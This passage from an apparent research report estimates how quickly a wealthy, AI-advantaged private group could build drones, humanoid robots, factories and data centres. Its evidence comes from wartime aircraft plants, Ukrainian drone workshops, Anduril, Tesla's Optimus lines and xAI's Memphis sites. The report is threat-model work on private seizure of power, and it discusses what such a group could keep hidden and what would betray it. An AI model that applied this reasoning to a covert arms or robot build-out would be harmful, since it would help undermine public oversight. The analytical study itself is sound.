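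The growth in factory space suggests that money alone achieved a good deal. Floor space for airframes, engines and propellers rose from 13 million square feet in January 1940 to 25 million a year later, when most of the new American contracts were only just starting. Two years after that, with Washington paying for nearly everything and the country at war, it had reached 117 million. Floor space slightly less than doubled in 1940, then slightly more than doubled each year on average, though the later rate was harder to sustain from a much larger base. The British and French also needed permission to buy. An American arms embargo blocked their purchases for the first two months of the war in Europe, and the President had to approve the sale of newer models.

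Money was much less effective with car makers, who were having their best years since 1929. None would convert its factories unless all its competitors did the same, because it would have lost its place in the market. Aircraft makers also resisted, refusing to sign contracts after Congress cut the maximum profit on them from 12% to 8% in June 1940. By August the War Department had funds for 4,000 aircraft but contracts for only 33. Congress gave way in October, replacing the limit with a tax on excess profits and letting firms write off new plants over five years.

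The government ended the stalemate among the car makers by halting all production of passenger cars and light trucks after 31 January 1942, so no firm could gain by holding out. The companies had insisted that at most 15% of their machine tools could make munitions, but by June about 66% were doing war work. That shift took less than five months. It was the fastest step in this history and the one that depended most on powers only a state has. A private group could buy one car maker and convert it, but it could not stop the others from making cars or bidding for the same steel.

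The US government also supplied 89% of the $3.84 billion spent on aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945, and it paid the extra cost of round-the-clock construction. It rationed steel, copper and aluminium among manufacturers. It excused key technicians from military service, ran some plants itself when strikes threatened to close them, and in early 1945 released 1,000 soldiers to work in an aluminium plant.

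An AI company with enormous revenue could supply the money that the government supplied, and perhaps the guaranteed purchases. It couldn't impose rationing, so it would have to outbid everyone else, which gets more expensive as the build-out grows. It would also have no substitute for a legal order that binds its competitors.

### Drones from workshops, shells from factories

Ukrainian drone makers avoided most of the start-up delay. Denain and Rivière report that Ukraine's FPV drone production began in artisan workshops, without traditional factories, and grew to over two million a year. *Industrial scaling*, a page on a personal website and so a weak source, puts output at a few thousand drones in 2022, more than two million in 2024 and four million in 2025, with a target of seven million for 2026. The number of manufacturers rose from about ten to about 500 in three years.

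If these figures are roughly right, Ukraine's output rose several hundredfold in two years, then doubled, and would grow by three-quarters in 2026. The worldwide multiplier of 1.32x does not show this growth, probably because hobby drones and other makers' output outweighed Ukraine's early production. Like Ukraine, a private group would start from almost nothing, so Ukraine's figures are the better comparison.

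The work is mostly assembly by hand. Tsybulko, a Ukrainian commentator who ridiculed a Defence Ministry plan for 20 million drones a year, estimated in an opinion post that one worker finishes about six FPV drones per shift, including programming and calibration. At that rate, about 2,200 workers a day, over 300 working days, could have assembled all four million drones in 2025. Willow Run employed more than 42,000 people at its peak, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a longer version of the museum's text. Even if Tsybulko's estimate is wrong by a factor of three, assembly would not limit output.

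A drone workshop can open quickly because other industries already make the motors, cameras and circuit boards it assembles. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about seven billion cameras a year, and they expect propellers, and possibly chips, to run short first if drone output grew many times over. An observer who looked only for new factories could therefore miss a drone programme, but large purchases of parts would be harder to hide.

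The Ukrainian state supplied much of the demand and some of the money. In April 2023 it launched Brave1, a defence technology programme, and paid grants through a public marketplace to avoid its own slow procurement. A wealthy private group could do without the state's demand and money, but it would have no legal way to arm its drones with explosives as Ukraine does, because governments control who may make or buy explosive charges. It would also be building in a country at peace, where 500 workshops making attack drones would attract attention that they did not attract in Ukraine.

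Western shell production grew slowly even though governments had the money and motive to buy more. American and European output was flat before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and then grew about 1.7x a year. Shells are much simpler than bombers, but making them takes heavy forging equipment and explosives plants, which few firms own and nobody can improvise in a workshop. Western governments also kept civilian industries running, whereas the US government had shut down civilian industries in 1942.

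Shells may therefore be the best available guide to how fast a specialised arms industry can expand for a rich buyer without compulsion, and their output doubled in a little over a year. Even that pace is too optimistic for a private group, because the buyers were governments that nobody suspected of planning a coup at home. A group that could choose its weapon would do better with one it could make from civilian parts, and Ukraine's experience suggests that this takes neither a large factory nor much help from a state.

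### A new private arms factory: Arsenal-1

Anduril, an American company that makes drones and other autonomous weapons, is trying to bring some of the same advantages to larger weapons. In January 2025 it announced Arsenal-1, a factory campus near Columbus, Ohio. The first product made there is the Fury, an unmanned jet that flies alongside piloted fighters. Anduril planned to begin production in July 2026 but began in March, according to Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury autonomous aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio*. The first Ohio-built Fury left the line on 27 July 2026, 557 days after the announcement.

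That is about 18 months, the same as Willow Run took from contract to first bomber and as the American wartime average from the start of construction. The match is partly coincidence, since the periods are measured from different starting points and a Fury is smaller than a B-24. Still, modern design software and building methods did not produce the first aircraft any faster than in 1942.

Arsenal-1 is also far from finished. On the day the first Fury came off the production line, the main hangar was incomplete and a second building across the street was only a shell, according to WVXU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026). The campus then had about 140 workers. By 19 October it had more than 300, according to a company figure in J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026), ahead of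 the roughly 250 Anduril had planned for the end of the year. The present line can make up to 150 aircraft a year. The full campus is due in 2035, with five million square feet of floor space and capacity for tens of thousands of autonomous systems a year.

Part of the speed came from the design. Stone (2026), in *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days*, reports that Anduril planned for manufacture from the first prototype. It chose aluminium over titanium, borrowed composite methods from makers of pleasure boats, and used a commercial business-jet engine with a well-established supply chain. Ford, by contrast, had to adapt a bomber that another firm had designed for small-scale production. Designing around civilian parts also reduces the need for a state that can ration scarce materials, so it is one of the lessons a private group could more easily apply.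 Anduril also had a head start because it already had plants in several American states and in Australia.

Government support was still substantial. Ohio's development agency gave $310 million in grants, more than a third of Anduril's $910 million commitment. A state tax credit could be worth over $450 million more by 2055, according to WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026). The county had spent 20 years preparing sites for manufacturers before Anduril came. Most importantly, the US Air Force is the customer, and in June 2026 it selected Anduril to move the Fury into production. Anduril had begun work on the line three months earlier, so it took some risk, but it knew the buyer well.

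Anduril's next large project relies even more openly on the state. The company will invest $3.7 billion in a Maryland shipyard for submarine parts, as part of a $6.6 billion programme with the Navy (Gomes and Tiwary, 2026, *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production*).

Government checks can also slow weapons production. An Anduril executive complained to the House Select Committee on the CCP about delays from verification, certification and testing, though he has an obvious interest in lighter rules. A group that meant to use its weapons itself could skip those steps. But Arsenal-1 is acceptable to its neighbours because the government ordered the aircraft, and such a group could not give that explanation.

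### The programmes that failed

Most of the cases in this record are successes, which biases the estimates towards speed. Denain and Rivière looked for shocks that had forced production up quickly, so their list would exclude any shock that failed to raise output. The official average of 31 months to full output presumably also leaves out plants that never reached it. One of these was the Higgins Aircraft factory in New Orleans, on which the American government spent more than $23 million and from which it received two transport planes before the war ended. Attempts to save aluminium by building aircraft from steel and wood were also disappointing.

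Private failures are probably even harder to find. Willow Run's troubles are well known because the public paid for the plant and Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, visited it twice. A company that funded its own secret factory and gave up after two years might leave no record beyond the building itself.

Wartime output figures understate what some plants could have produced. Ford was planning for 650 bombers a month in September 1944 when the government cut its order, so the plant's maximum output was never tested. Several other wartime plants also had more capacity than the armed forces needed by then. This biases estimates of peak output, but not of the start-up delay.

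## How fast robots and factories are being built now

Wartime plants usually took two to three years to reach full output, with government backing. Robot and car makers now build factories as ordinary companies, so their record is a closer guide to what a private group could do. Denain and Rivière wrote the fullest survey. They again assume human managers and workers, and leave out the possibility that robots might build more robots.

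### Robot output in 2025 and 2026

The table gives their estimates of world output in 2025 and its growth rate since 2022. Humanoids have a roughly human-shaped body, and quadrupeds walk on four legs. Robotic arms do jobs such as welding on production lines, and most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners.

| Type of robot | World output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
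| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | just under 3 years |

Humanoids have the shortest doubling time, but their trend is the least reliable in the table. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or publicity, since the machines can't yet do much useful work, and this demand is unlikely to keep doubling. Extending the trend to 2031 would give about 75 million humanoids a year, a projection Denain and Rivière treat as far more speculative than their others.

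The number of humanoid robots shipped in 2025 is uncertain. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 worldwide. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that Chinese makers alone shipped 14,400, about 80% of the world total, which implies a total of about 18,000. Analysts may disagree about what counts as a humanoid, since some of the machines roll on wheels.

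Growth continued in 2026, though perhaps more slowly. Makers shipped over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, roughly double the number in the second half of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). They shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to newer Counterpoint data in ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, a little over three times that of 2025, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. But the second half would then exceed the first by only about 45%.

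Chinese firms made more than 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Most of the world's experience in making them is therefore in China, far from an American group that wanted to start building them.

Output is growing much more slowly for industrial robots, which already do most of the paid work done by robots. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and 354,000 of those were in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that rate, annual installations would double in about ten years.

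A rich group that tried to buy a large share of the world's supply of industrial robots would be limited by how fast the makers could expand, not by money. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations worldwide at $16.7 billion. Tesla alone planned to invest more than $25 billion in 2026, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Robot makers are planning for growth of about 7% a year.

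Quadruped robots matter for coercion out of proportion to their numbers, because customers already use them for security and surveillance. Chinese makers, led by Unitree, have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600.

### From an empty site to full output

A factory project starts with a site that has permits, road access and enough electricity. Builders then put up the structure, which takes about 2,000 people for a plant the size of Tesla's largest. Next, the company installs tools such as machining centres, conveyors and test equipment. Denain and Rivière consider the production line more important than the building around it.

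Process qualification comes next. Engineers make trial units, measure them and adjust the machines until the line reliably turns out good ones. Output then rises from a few units a day to the planned rate, a period manufacturers call the ramp. Workers can train during construction, since most of the jobs don't require advanced skills.

Tesla's retrofit in Fremont, California, is the best recent example of these stages for a humanoid robot. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that Tesla would stop making two car models there to free space for its robot, Optimus. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), which covers the months to March, already lists the robot line as under construction. The last of the cars left the old line in early May, and Tesla cleared that line in 46 days, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. On 21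 October, about five and a half months after the last car, Tesla announced that the robot line had started production.

Scaling up production will take much longer. Most of the equipment for a million robots a year was in place by October, but Musk expected it to take at least another year to reach the target of 20,000 a week. He said there were about ten thousand details to get right, according to ITHome's *特斯拉开始在弗里蒙特工厂生产 Optimus 人形机器人* (2026). Tesla has not disclosed how many robots the line has made, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026).

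The table compares Fremont with other build times. The general figures and the Shanghai and Louisville cases come from Denain and Rivière.

| Project | Time to first output |
|---|---|
| New plant in China, at best | 6 to 9 months |
| New plant in China, usually | 10 to 12 months |
| Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, from groundbreaking to trial cars | 8 months |
| New plant in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
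| Retrofit of an American car plant | 6 to 10 months |
| Ford's Louisville plant, from petrol to electric vehicles | 8 to 10 months |
| Tesla's Fremont line, from last car to first robots | about 5.5 months |

MacAskill and Moorhouse give ten months for the Shanghai plant, perhaps because they count to a later milestone. Such differences matter less than the gap in construction time between China and the West, which is more than a year. A company in China gains little from converting an old plant, because it can build a new one just as quickly.

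Tesla is also building a larger Optimus factory in Texas, which shows how long new construction takes even for an experienced American company. Tesla listed it as under construction in the first quarter of 2026. The steel frame was nearly complete by October, and production should begin around the summer of 2027, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026). That is at least 15 months from construction to production, on a site where Tesla already had a working factory. A newcomer would also have to find land and obtain power and permits.

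Retrofit times also exclude much of the work, because they usually start when the old line stops, after the owner has designed the new product and ordered the machines. Ford and Tesla already owned their plants, whereas an AI company would have to buy one. Tesla had been working on Optimus since 2021, so the five and a half months at Fremont came after about five years of development. An AI-advantaged group might shorten that development considerably, but it would still need to build prototypes and test them until parts wore out.

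### Which parts run out first

A finished factory still needs parts. Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots the world's present output of each part could supply if all of it went to robots. They find that cameras, bearings, batteries, wiring and small motion sensors are plentiful enough for ten or even a hundred times today's robot output. Other parts would run out sooner:

| Part | Humanoids a year that world output could supply |
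|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | about 4.5 million |

Reducers run out first because a humanoid needs one at each major joint, or 20 to 40 in all. Planetary reducers suit joints that carry weight, such as those in the thighs, cycloidal ones are common in elbows, and strain wave ones fit into wrists and fingers. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six each. It also makes about two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for the same number of humanoids at four each.

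The real limit is lower, because car plants, machine tools and other robots also need reducers. It also depends on the robot's design. Denain and Rivière assume a fairly cheap robot with simple hands, while Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (small motor units) in each hand. If other makers copied Tesla's design, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers, and the limit would fall below 170,000.

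Reducers are easier to make than computer chips, however, because they need tolerances of only micrometres and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and could grow 10 to 30 times if demand for robots soared. The limit of 500,000 therefore applies more to the next year or two than to the 2030s.

World output also overstates what any one buyer can get. Musk has named Chinese restrictions on rare-earth magnets as one of Optimus's problems. He also told investors that "with Optimus, there is no supply chain", according to a transcript on AllMind. Electric cars could use existing wheels, mirrors and windscreens, but nearly every part of Optimus is new, so Tesla makes many of the parts itself. A private group could avoid some of this work by buying existing parts, as Anduril did with the Fury's engine, but its robot would probably be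 less capable.

### A group that wants 100,000 humanoids a year

If an AI-advantaged group in the United States made 100,000 humanoid robots a year, it would be making about six times the world's 2025 output and nearly twice the likely total for 2026. The robots would need 600,000 planetary and 400,000 cycloidal reducers a year, a fifth of world output of each. If each robot had complex hands like Tesla's, the share could rise to 60% or more.

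The group could probably afford this. Musk has suggested a price of $20,000 to $30,000 for Optimus at full scale, so a year's output would be worth $2 billion to $3 billion. Getting the reducers would be harder, since the makers have other customers and would need time and firm orders to expand. An order that large would also stand out in a small industry.

To estimate floor space, Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, the American firm Agility Robotics' humanoid factory, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, which gives about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the figure for cars. At that density the group would need about 1.1 million square feet, a little over a third of Ford's Louisville plant.

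But no humanoid factory that Denain and Rivière describe has reached that density. RoboFab now makes 150 to 500 robots a year, and at its output per square foot the group would need at least 14 million square feet. The smaller estimate is plausible only because car plants reach a similar density with a larger product.

The number of workers is just as uncertain. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same number of workers per square foot, a plant of 1.1 million square feet would employ nearly 8,000. Under Denain and Rivière's assumption for a large industry, which is based on car and battery plants, it would employ 400 to 1,200. The number of workers affects how hard the plant would be to keep secret, as well as its cost.

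How long the project takes depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. Other steps can run late without delaying the factory. An output of 100,000 robots a year is about 2,000 a week, a tenth of Tesla's target at Fremont. According to supply-chain reports in September, Tesla planned to reach 2,500 a week by the end of 2026, about five months after its intended start. The start then slipped, so five months is optimistic for the ramp, and the table uses 5 to 12 months.

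| | New US plant | Converted US plant |
|---|---|---|
| Until the first robot | 24 months or more | 6 to 10 months |
| From the first robot to 2,000 a week | 5 to 12 months | 5 to 12 months |
| Total | 29 to 36 months or more | 11 to 22 months |

The site and the building determine how soon a new plant can open. During those two years the group can finish the robot's design, order machines, sign contracts for reducers and train staff. AI that did all of this in half the time would barely change the opening date. To open sooner, the group would need faster permits, construction or deliveries of heavy equipment.

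Converting an existing plant avoids the wait for a new building, so the opening date depends on the robot's design, the delivery of machines, the qualification of the process and the supply of reducers. Much of this is engineering, so a large lead in AI would help a group more in a converted plant than on an empty site. Slow deliveries of special machinery could still cancel the advantage, as they did in the wartime car-engine factories.

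These times exclude buying the plant and obtaining a design, either of which could take longer than the retrofit. They also exclude any speedup from robots that build robots. Denain and Rivière expect that speedup only after the first few waves of production, so it would do little for a group still trying to open its first factory. If output rose steadily over 12 months to 2,000 robots a week, the plant would make about 50,000 in its first year. It would make fewer if growth started slowly, as Musk expects for Optimus.

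### What current robots can do in paid work

Most humanoid robots do not yet do factory work. In the first half of 2026, by Counterpoint's count, more than 60% went into entertainment, research or collecting training data, and about 19% went into services such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehouses for 5%, or about 4,000 robots combined. Factories probably installed about 300,000 industrial robots in the same six months.

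The pattern was much the same in the third quarter. Theme parks, tourist sites, pharmacies and reception desks accounted for most of the growth, and AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots in one company's theme parks by the end of the year. Counterpoint still describes manufacturing and warehouse use as proof of concept, but it expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027, so that description could soon be out of date.

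Smart Analytics Global, the firm behind the figures in WAM, gives a more favourable estimate, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70% of shipments. The two firms may only be classifying robots differently, since a robot that a shopping centre hires to dance could count as either commercial or entertainment. Neither estimate measures how much work the robots did after delivery.

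Robots are doing real work in a few places. AgiBot's robots load machines and do some assembly at Longcheer, an electronics firm, and Joyson, which makes car parts. Galbot's robots work in pharmacies, where one project has moved from a trial to daily operation. Counterpoint notes that running a shop around the clock exposes reliability problems that laboratory tests miss. Denain and Rivière expect early demand to come mainly from logistics, warehouses and light manufacturing, where robots do not need dexterous hands.

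Tesla's plans suggest that its Optimus robot still needs a lot of work. The first robots will go to what Tesla calls Optimus Academy, where 10,000 to 20,000 of them will practise tasks and generate training data. Musk expects work on the robot's design, reliability and service life to last until the end of 2027. Tesla would deliver it to other companies only after that, for dangerous or repetitive jobs.

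Industrial robots are far more useful, but they do narrow tasks and depend on people for the rest. South Korea uses them most intensively, with 1,066 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). That is still more than nine employees per robot. The world average is 152 robots, or about 66 employees per robot.

A group that owned 100,000 of today's humanoid robots would therefore gain little power from them. The robots could carry boxes, greet visitors and perform in shows, but they could not staff a factory without people, let alone replace soldiers.

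Better AI could make the same fleet more valuable without any new construction. A company can send new software to every robot at once, and Denain and Rivière note that software has often made up for limited hardware. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, for example, has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. An observer should therefore also ask what a fleet's motors and hands could do under much better control, and who can update its software. But software cannot make a gearbox last longer, and ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) describes running for long periods without frequent repairs or broken parts as a major hurdle for Optimus.

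## How fast private firms build data centres and power supply

AI companies, like the robot makers, are putting up large buildings quickly. An AI-advantaged group would most likely come from one of these companies. Their data centres cost tens of billions of dollars each, but money has not held them back much. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) forecasts that the 14 largest listed operators will invest close to $750 billion in 2026. These companies' build times therefore show which delays remain when a private firm can pay for almost anything.

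The usual measure of a data centre's size is the electric power it can use. One gigawatt is more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Land, buildings and utility works account for $12 billion of that, and servers and networks for the rest.

### From cleared land to a gigawatt

Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks large sites with satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures from when workers begin clearing land to when the site first operates, and to when the whole site, including its cooling, can draw one gigawatt. *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (GlobeSt, January 2026) reported a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. No tracked site had reached a gigawatt by then, so the range rested partly on forecasts.

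The table uses newer dates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Meta Prometheus*, and from its record of Microsoft's Wisconsin site. Most of these sources give only the computers' power, so the last column adds Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other overheads.

| Site | Months to first operation | Months to one gigawatt |
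|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (xAI) | 8 | 16 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 16 | 25 |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 16 | 29 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 30 | not reached after 38 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 33 | not reached, still expanding |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 41 | about 63, on present plans |

The slow projects are weak evidence of how fast a company in a hurry could build. Meta began Prometheus as a conventional data centre and switched it to AI only in early 2025. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

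Sources also disagree about how long the same project took. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says work at New Carlisle started in September 2024 and seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI saw land clearing there in February 2024 and puts the same seven buildings in operation in June 2025, 16 months later.

Forecasts have been more accurate for opening dates than for full size. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for March 2026, and the site opened on 16 April. But Quartz (2026) reported in May that five sites should reach a gigawatt during the year, and Epoch AI's later figures show that only three had done so by November. Colossus 2 took nearly 16 months against a target of 12.

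### xAI's two sites in Memphis

The fastest builder was xAI, Musk's AI company, which SpaceX now owns. It started both of its builds from an existing building. On 24 April 2024 it began converting a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus 1. By 2 September, 131 days later, the site had 139 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt) of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that the usual claim is 122 days, for a job that others had told xAI would take two years. The site reached 340 MW in July 2025.

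Colossus 2 followed a few miles away:

| Date | Event | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Land clearing starts beside an existing building | none |
| July 2025 | xAI buys a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the state line | none |
| 19 October 2025 | First computers run, on gas turbines and batteries | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | Second group of computers runs | 490 MW |
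| 15 June 2026 | Next expansion complete | 946 MW |
| Late 2026 | Further expansion | 1,246 MW |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's most recent ranking, while its November ranking listed the site at 946 MW. By either figure, the site doubled its computing power twice in the eight months after its first computers started running. The start-up delay also lasted eight months, so about half the time xAI took to reach a gigawatt passed before any computers were running.

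Renting took far less time than building. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of xAI's Colossus 1, with access to more than 300 MW within the month. xAI had taken 15 months to build the site to that size.

### What a builder waits for

Power is the main constraint. A company that wants a large grid connection applies to the local utility or grid operator, which studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load. If they cannot, someone must build new ones first, and a new transmission line needs a route, permits and equipment. Applicants wait in a queue, which includes "phantom" projects for which companies have requested power without firm plans to build.

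| Item | Reported wait in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grid connection in many of the main AI regions | 4 to 7 years |
| Some large gas turbines | more than 5 years |
| Power transformers | 128 to 144 weeks |
| Switchgear, which controls and protects circuits | 45 to 80 weeks |

The turbine figure comes from an Oak Ridge report that The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* mentions. The other figures have weaker sources. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, from Ambition Capital's newsletter for investors, gives the grid wait and says that two to three years often sufficed in 2024. *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a post on Introl's company blog, gives the transformer and switchgear waits.

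Colossus 2 took 16 months to build, so these waits do not apply to everyone. They are what suppliers tell new customers who ask for standard equipment. Firms in a hurry order before they have permission to build, or take smaller machines. Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, ordered ten turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024, a month before it applied for the air permit. It finished 360 MW of its own generation in January 2026, 13 months after the first order, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects.

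Land matters mainly for its access to power. Abilene covers 875 acres, and Epoch AI finds that distance from users hardly matters when companies choose a site. Money can mostly solve the problem of water. At least six of OpenAI's seven Stargate sites in the United States will recirculate their cooling water, which costs more than letting it evaporate. Skilled workers such as electricians are harder to find. Abilene had about 3,000 people on site in July 2025, and Introl puts the construction industry's shortage at 439,000 workers.

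Larger data centres do not always take longer to build. *Where are all the data centers*, an article in the sceptical newsletter Where's Your Ed At, describes a 1 MW site in North Carolina that took eleven months from ground-breaking to opening. xAI had 239 MW running at Colossus 2 in less time.

Analysts disagree about how common delays are. Introl cites a projection by Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the capacity planned for 2026 will be late. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data on the industry, considers such claims laughable, and reports that its forecast for the largest companies' own sites at the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% in six months. The two firms may be counting different projects, since many announced projects never start. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on 138 American projects, finds that build times have fallen by five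 months, but this covers only projects that break ground. Figures for projects that break ground are more useful for a private group if it already has a site, permission and power.

### Shortcuts and what they cost

Firms most often avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will do so with natural gas, and in *OpenAI Stargate*, Epoch AI expects this to save time but raise costs. xAI has gone furthest with on-site generation. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the company's own generating capacity at about 1.5 gigawatts, with grid power only at Colossus 1.

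Much of that capacity was rented. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that about 400 MW of the 600 MW of turbines owned by Solaris, a rental company, served xAI, which also accounted for 67% of Solaris's order book. The first firm to use this shortcut had therefore taken most of one supplier's turbines, and the next would have found fewer to rent.

Meta saved time on buildings instead. It put computers at Prometheus in weatherproof tents, and gave up backup diesel generators to do so, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). Workers cleared the land for one group of tents in June 2025 and had roofs on by January 2026. But faster construction did not help at the northern end of the site, where twelve finished tents stood idle at the end of August 2026, waiting for gas plants. Epoch AI expected six of the tents to start up by the end of November and the other six in mid-2028.

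xAI's shortcut cost it a long dispute over air pollution. The Southern Environmental Law Center says that xAI ran as many as 35 turbines at Colossus 1 without air permits from June 2024, according to International Business Times' *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*. xAI removed the unpermitted machines after the centre threatened to sue in June 2025. For Colossus 2 it put the turbines in Mississippi, where regulators let it run them for a year without a permit, as Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports. The regulators understood that the turbines would be temporary and would stay on flatbed trailers, which they treated as making them mobile and exempt.

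In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over at least 27 of these turbines. By July there were 59, according to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, holding that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. She had not yet decided whether to order an interim halt. Scientific American reports that neighbours complain of constant noise despite a $7 million sound wall.

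The site's computing power almost quadrupled between October 2025 and June 2026, while the dispute was still in its early stages. Mississippi permitted 41 permanent turbines in March. xAI says an agreed order now commits it to removing the temporary ones by July 2027, but they will have served their purpose by then.

State and federal governments also helped the company. *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the state issued the March permit a week after an xAI official discussed the project at the White House. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that in October the US Justice Department asked a court to declare that the department could end the NAACP's lawsuit. This was the fastest private build-out on record, and a group that governments distrusted could not count on the same help.

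### Bans and pauses

Officials have stopped other projects before construction. In Ohio, Lordstown has banned future data centres, and Wilmington's planning commission shelved a proposal from Amazon because of unanswered questions. Introl counts 54 local moratoriums that have blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects.

A local refusal often moves a project instead of ending it. When opposition in Memphis grew, xAI went across a state line and lost little time. A refusal by a whole state is harder to avoid. In August 2026 the governor of Texas, where Epoch AI tracks more large sites than in any other state, paused grid approvals for data centres. Such a pause mainly affects projects that still need a grid connection. A company that generates its own power is less exposed, but it still needs air permits for its turbines and a pipeline for its gas.

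The xAI case and the bans suggest that timing matters more than legal authority. A planning commission can stop a project with one vote before construction starts, but once the turbines are running, opponents must go to court, which has taken longer than construction.

### What carries over to factories

A new factory would compete with data centres for land, permits, substations and electricians. Using existing buildings should save time for both. The supply problem is also similar. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that makers of turbines, transformers and copper wire would have to build new factories to meet demand, and that these pay off only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. A reducer maker with one enormous customer would have the same reason to hesitate before expanding.

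A plant that assembles robots or drones needs much less power than a data centre, probably a small fraction of a gigawatt, so it might fit within an old industrial site's existing grid connection. An AI company could also spare that much from one of its own data centres. Smelters and chip plants, however, use a great deal of electricity.

Once the building is finished, a data centre can start operating much sooner than a factory. About two-thirds of the money spent on a data centre buys servers and network equipment that other firms have already made and tested, and Epoch AI assumes only 150 days from a finished roof to first operation. A factory owner still has to install and qualify machinery and then ramp up production, and Tesla expects the ramp at Fremont to take at least a year. The 16 months at Colossus 2 are therefore a fair guide to how soon a rich private firm could have a powered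 building, but they are too short an estimate for a firm that has to manufacture something in it.

AI could draft permit applications faster, but it could not move a buyer up the queue for a large turbine, because delivery dates depend on how many turbines manufacturers can produce and who ordered first.

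## What trials of AI on physical work have found

The factories and data centres described so far were built at the pace of today's builders and suppliers. An AI-advantaged group would hope to build faster, so it matters which stages of a physical project AI has already shortened in a measured trial. Few such trials exist, and most are small. AI companies ran several of them on their own products, and the results date quickly because the models keep improving. The trials with the clearest designs tested AI as a helper for people doing hands-on work, and two from the summer of 2025 had quite different results.

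### Helping people with hands-on work

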